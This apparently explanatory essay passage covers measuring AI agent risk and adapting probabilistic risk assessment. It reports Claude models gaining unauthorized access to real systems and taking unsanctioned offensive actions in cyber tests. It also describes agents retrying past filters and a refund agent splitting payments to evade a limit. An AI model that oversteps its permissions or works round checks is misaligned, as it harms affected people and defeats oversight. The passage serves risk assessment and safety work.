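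A single average rate would be misleading for such behavior, which depends heavily on the situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe, so the average rate is about one case per 120 million transcripts. But all four cases came from cybersecurity evaluations built by one partner, in which Claude was told it had no internet access when it did. The model had a comparable opportunity in few of the other transcripts.

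The rate can be far higher in a particular situation. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 36%. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards.

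These actions are not random slips like a mistyped amount. When Anthropic altered the transcript of one incident to make it clearer that the targets were real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* reports that the rate of severely harmful actions in recreated scenarios fell from 82% to about 31–33% with newer models. Such rates may depend on what training rewards. A model trained mainly on tasks where only completion counted may be more likely to work around an obstacle than to report it.

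Persistence also makes an agent more likely to get past a check. Suppose a filter misses 5% of forbidden actions. An agent that attempts one by accident gets past the filter 5% of the time. If the agent instead tries ten different ways, and the filter's misses are independent, at least one attempt succeeds about 40% of the time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that limits such retries by blocking an attempt to escape a test environment, ending the task and alerting a human.

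A deployer can measure a workaround once someone has thought of it. Here, the deployer would send the agent many refund requests above the limit and count how often it splits the payment. If 1% of requests exceed the limit and the agent splits 5% of those, that adds 5 wrong payments per 10,000 requests, and these are larger than the other wrong payments. The deployer could also vary the wording of the instructions, because Anthropic thinks some of its failures might not have happened if the tasks had clearly stated the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits.

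### Probabilistic risk assessment when the list is incomplete

A workaround that nobody has thought of is harder to account for. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) argues that traditional PRA needs changes for this reason. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers and combine their known failure rates, but a neural network doesn't divide into parts this way, and an AI system may fail in ways its designers didn't anticipate.

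The refund estimate avoids part of this objection because it divides the agent's work into steps but treats the model as a whole. We can count how often the agent opens the wrong order without knowing which part of the network processes order numbers. However, the agent could still fail in ways nobody anticipated.

In Wisakanto and colleagues' framework, assessors look for hazards by going through a system's capabilities, its knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the areas of life it could affect. For the refund agent, an assessor could start with the payment tool and list everything it permits, including several payments on one order, instead of only what the procedure requires. Assessors then place each risk in a broad band of likelihood, typically spanning an order of magnitude, because precise probabilities would be unjustified for events with little or no history. A deployer could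 use measured rates for ordinary errors and a band, such as 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 requests, for workarounds it has not tested.

Jackson and colleagues are more doubtful that a longer list solves the problem. Participants in their workshop thought that many current methods effectively give a lower bound on risk, because analysts can model only some scenarios. They were also skeptical of adding detail when data are poor, since this can create a false sense of accuracy. Their main concern was catastrophic risk, where there are few outcomes to check a model against. A refund agent produces outcomes every day, so its deployer can find out how incomplete the list is.

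The deployer can check the calculated total against a direct count. If the calculated total is 52 wrong payments per 10,000 requests and an audit of real refunds finds 90, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Either some of the rates are wrong or the list is missing a cause, and reading the 90 cases should show which. Jackson and colleagues similarly recommend using several models of the same risk, because disagreement between them reveals which assumptions matter.

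The audit can also miss harm, because it finds only what appears in the records the auditor checks. Comparing database states, for example, would not show that the agent had submitted a form on someone else's website. A workaround that happens once in a million requests would probably not appear among 10,000 refunds either. For failures that rare, the deployer has to rely on restrictions, as with very large payments.
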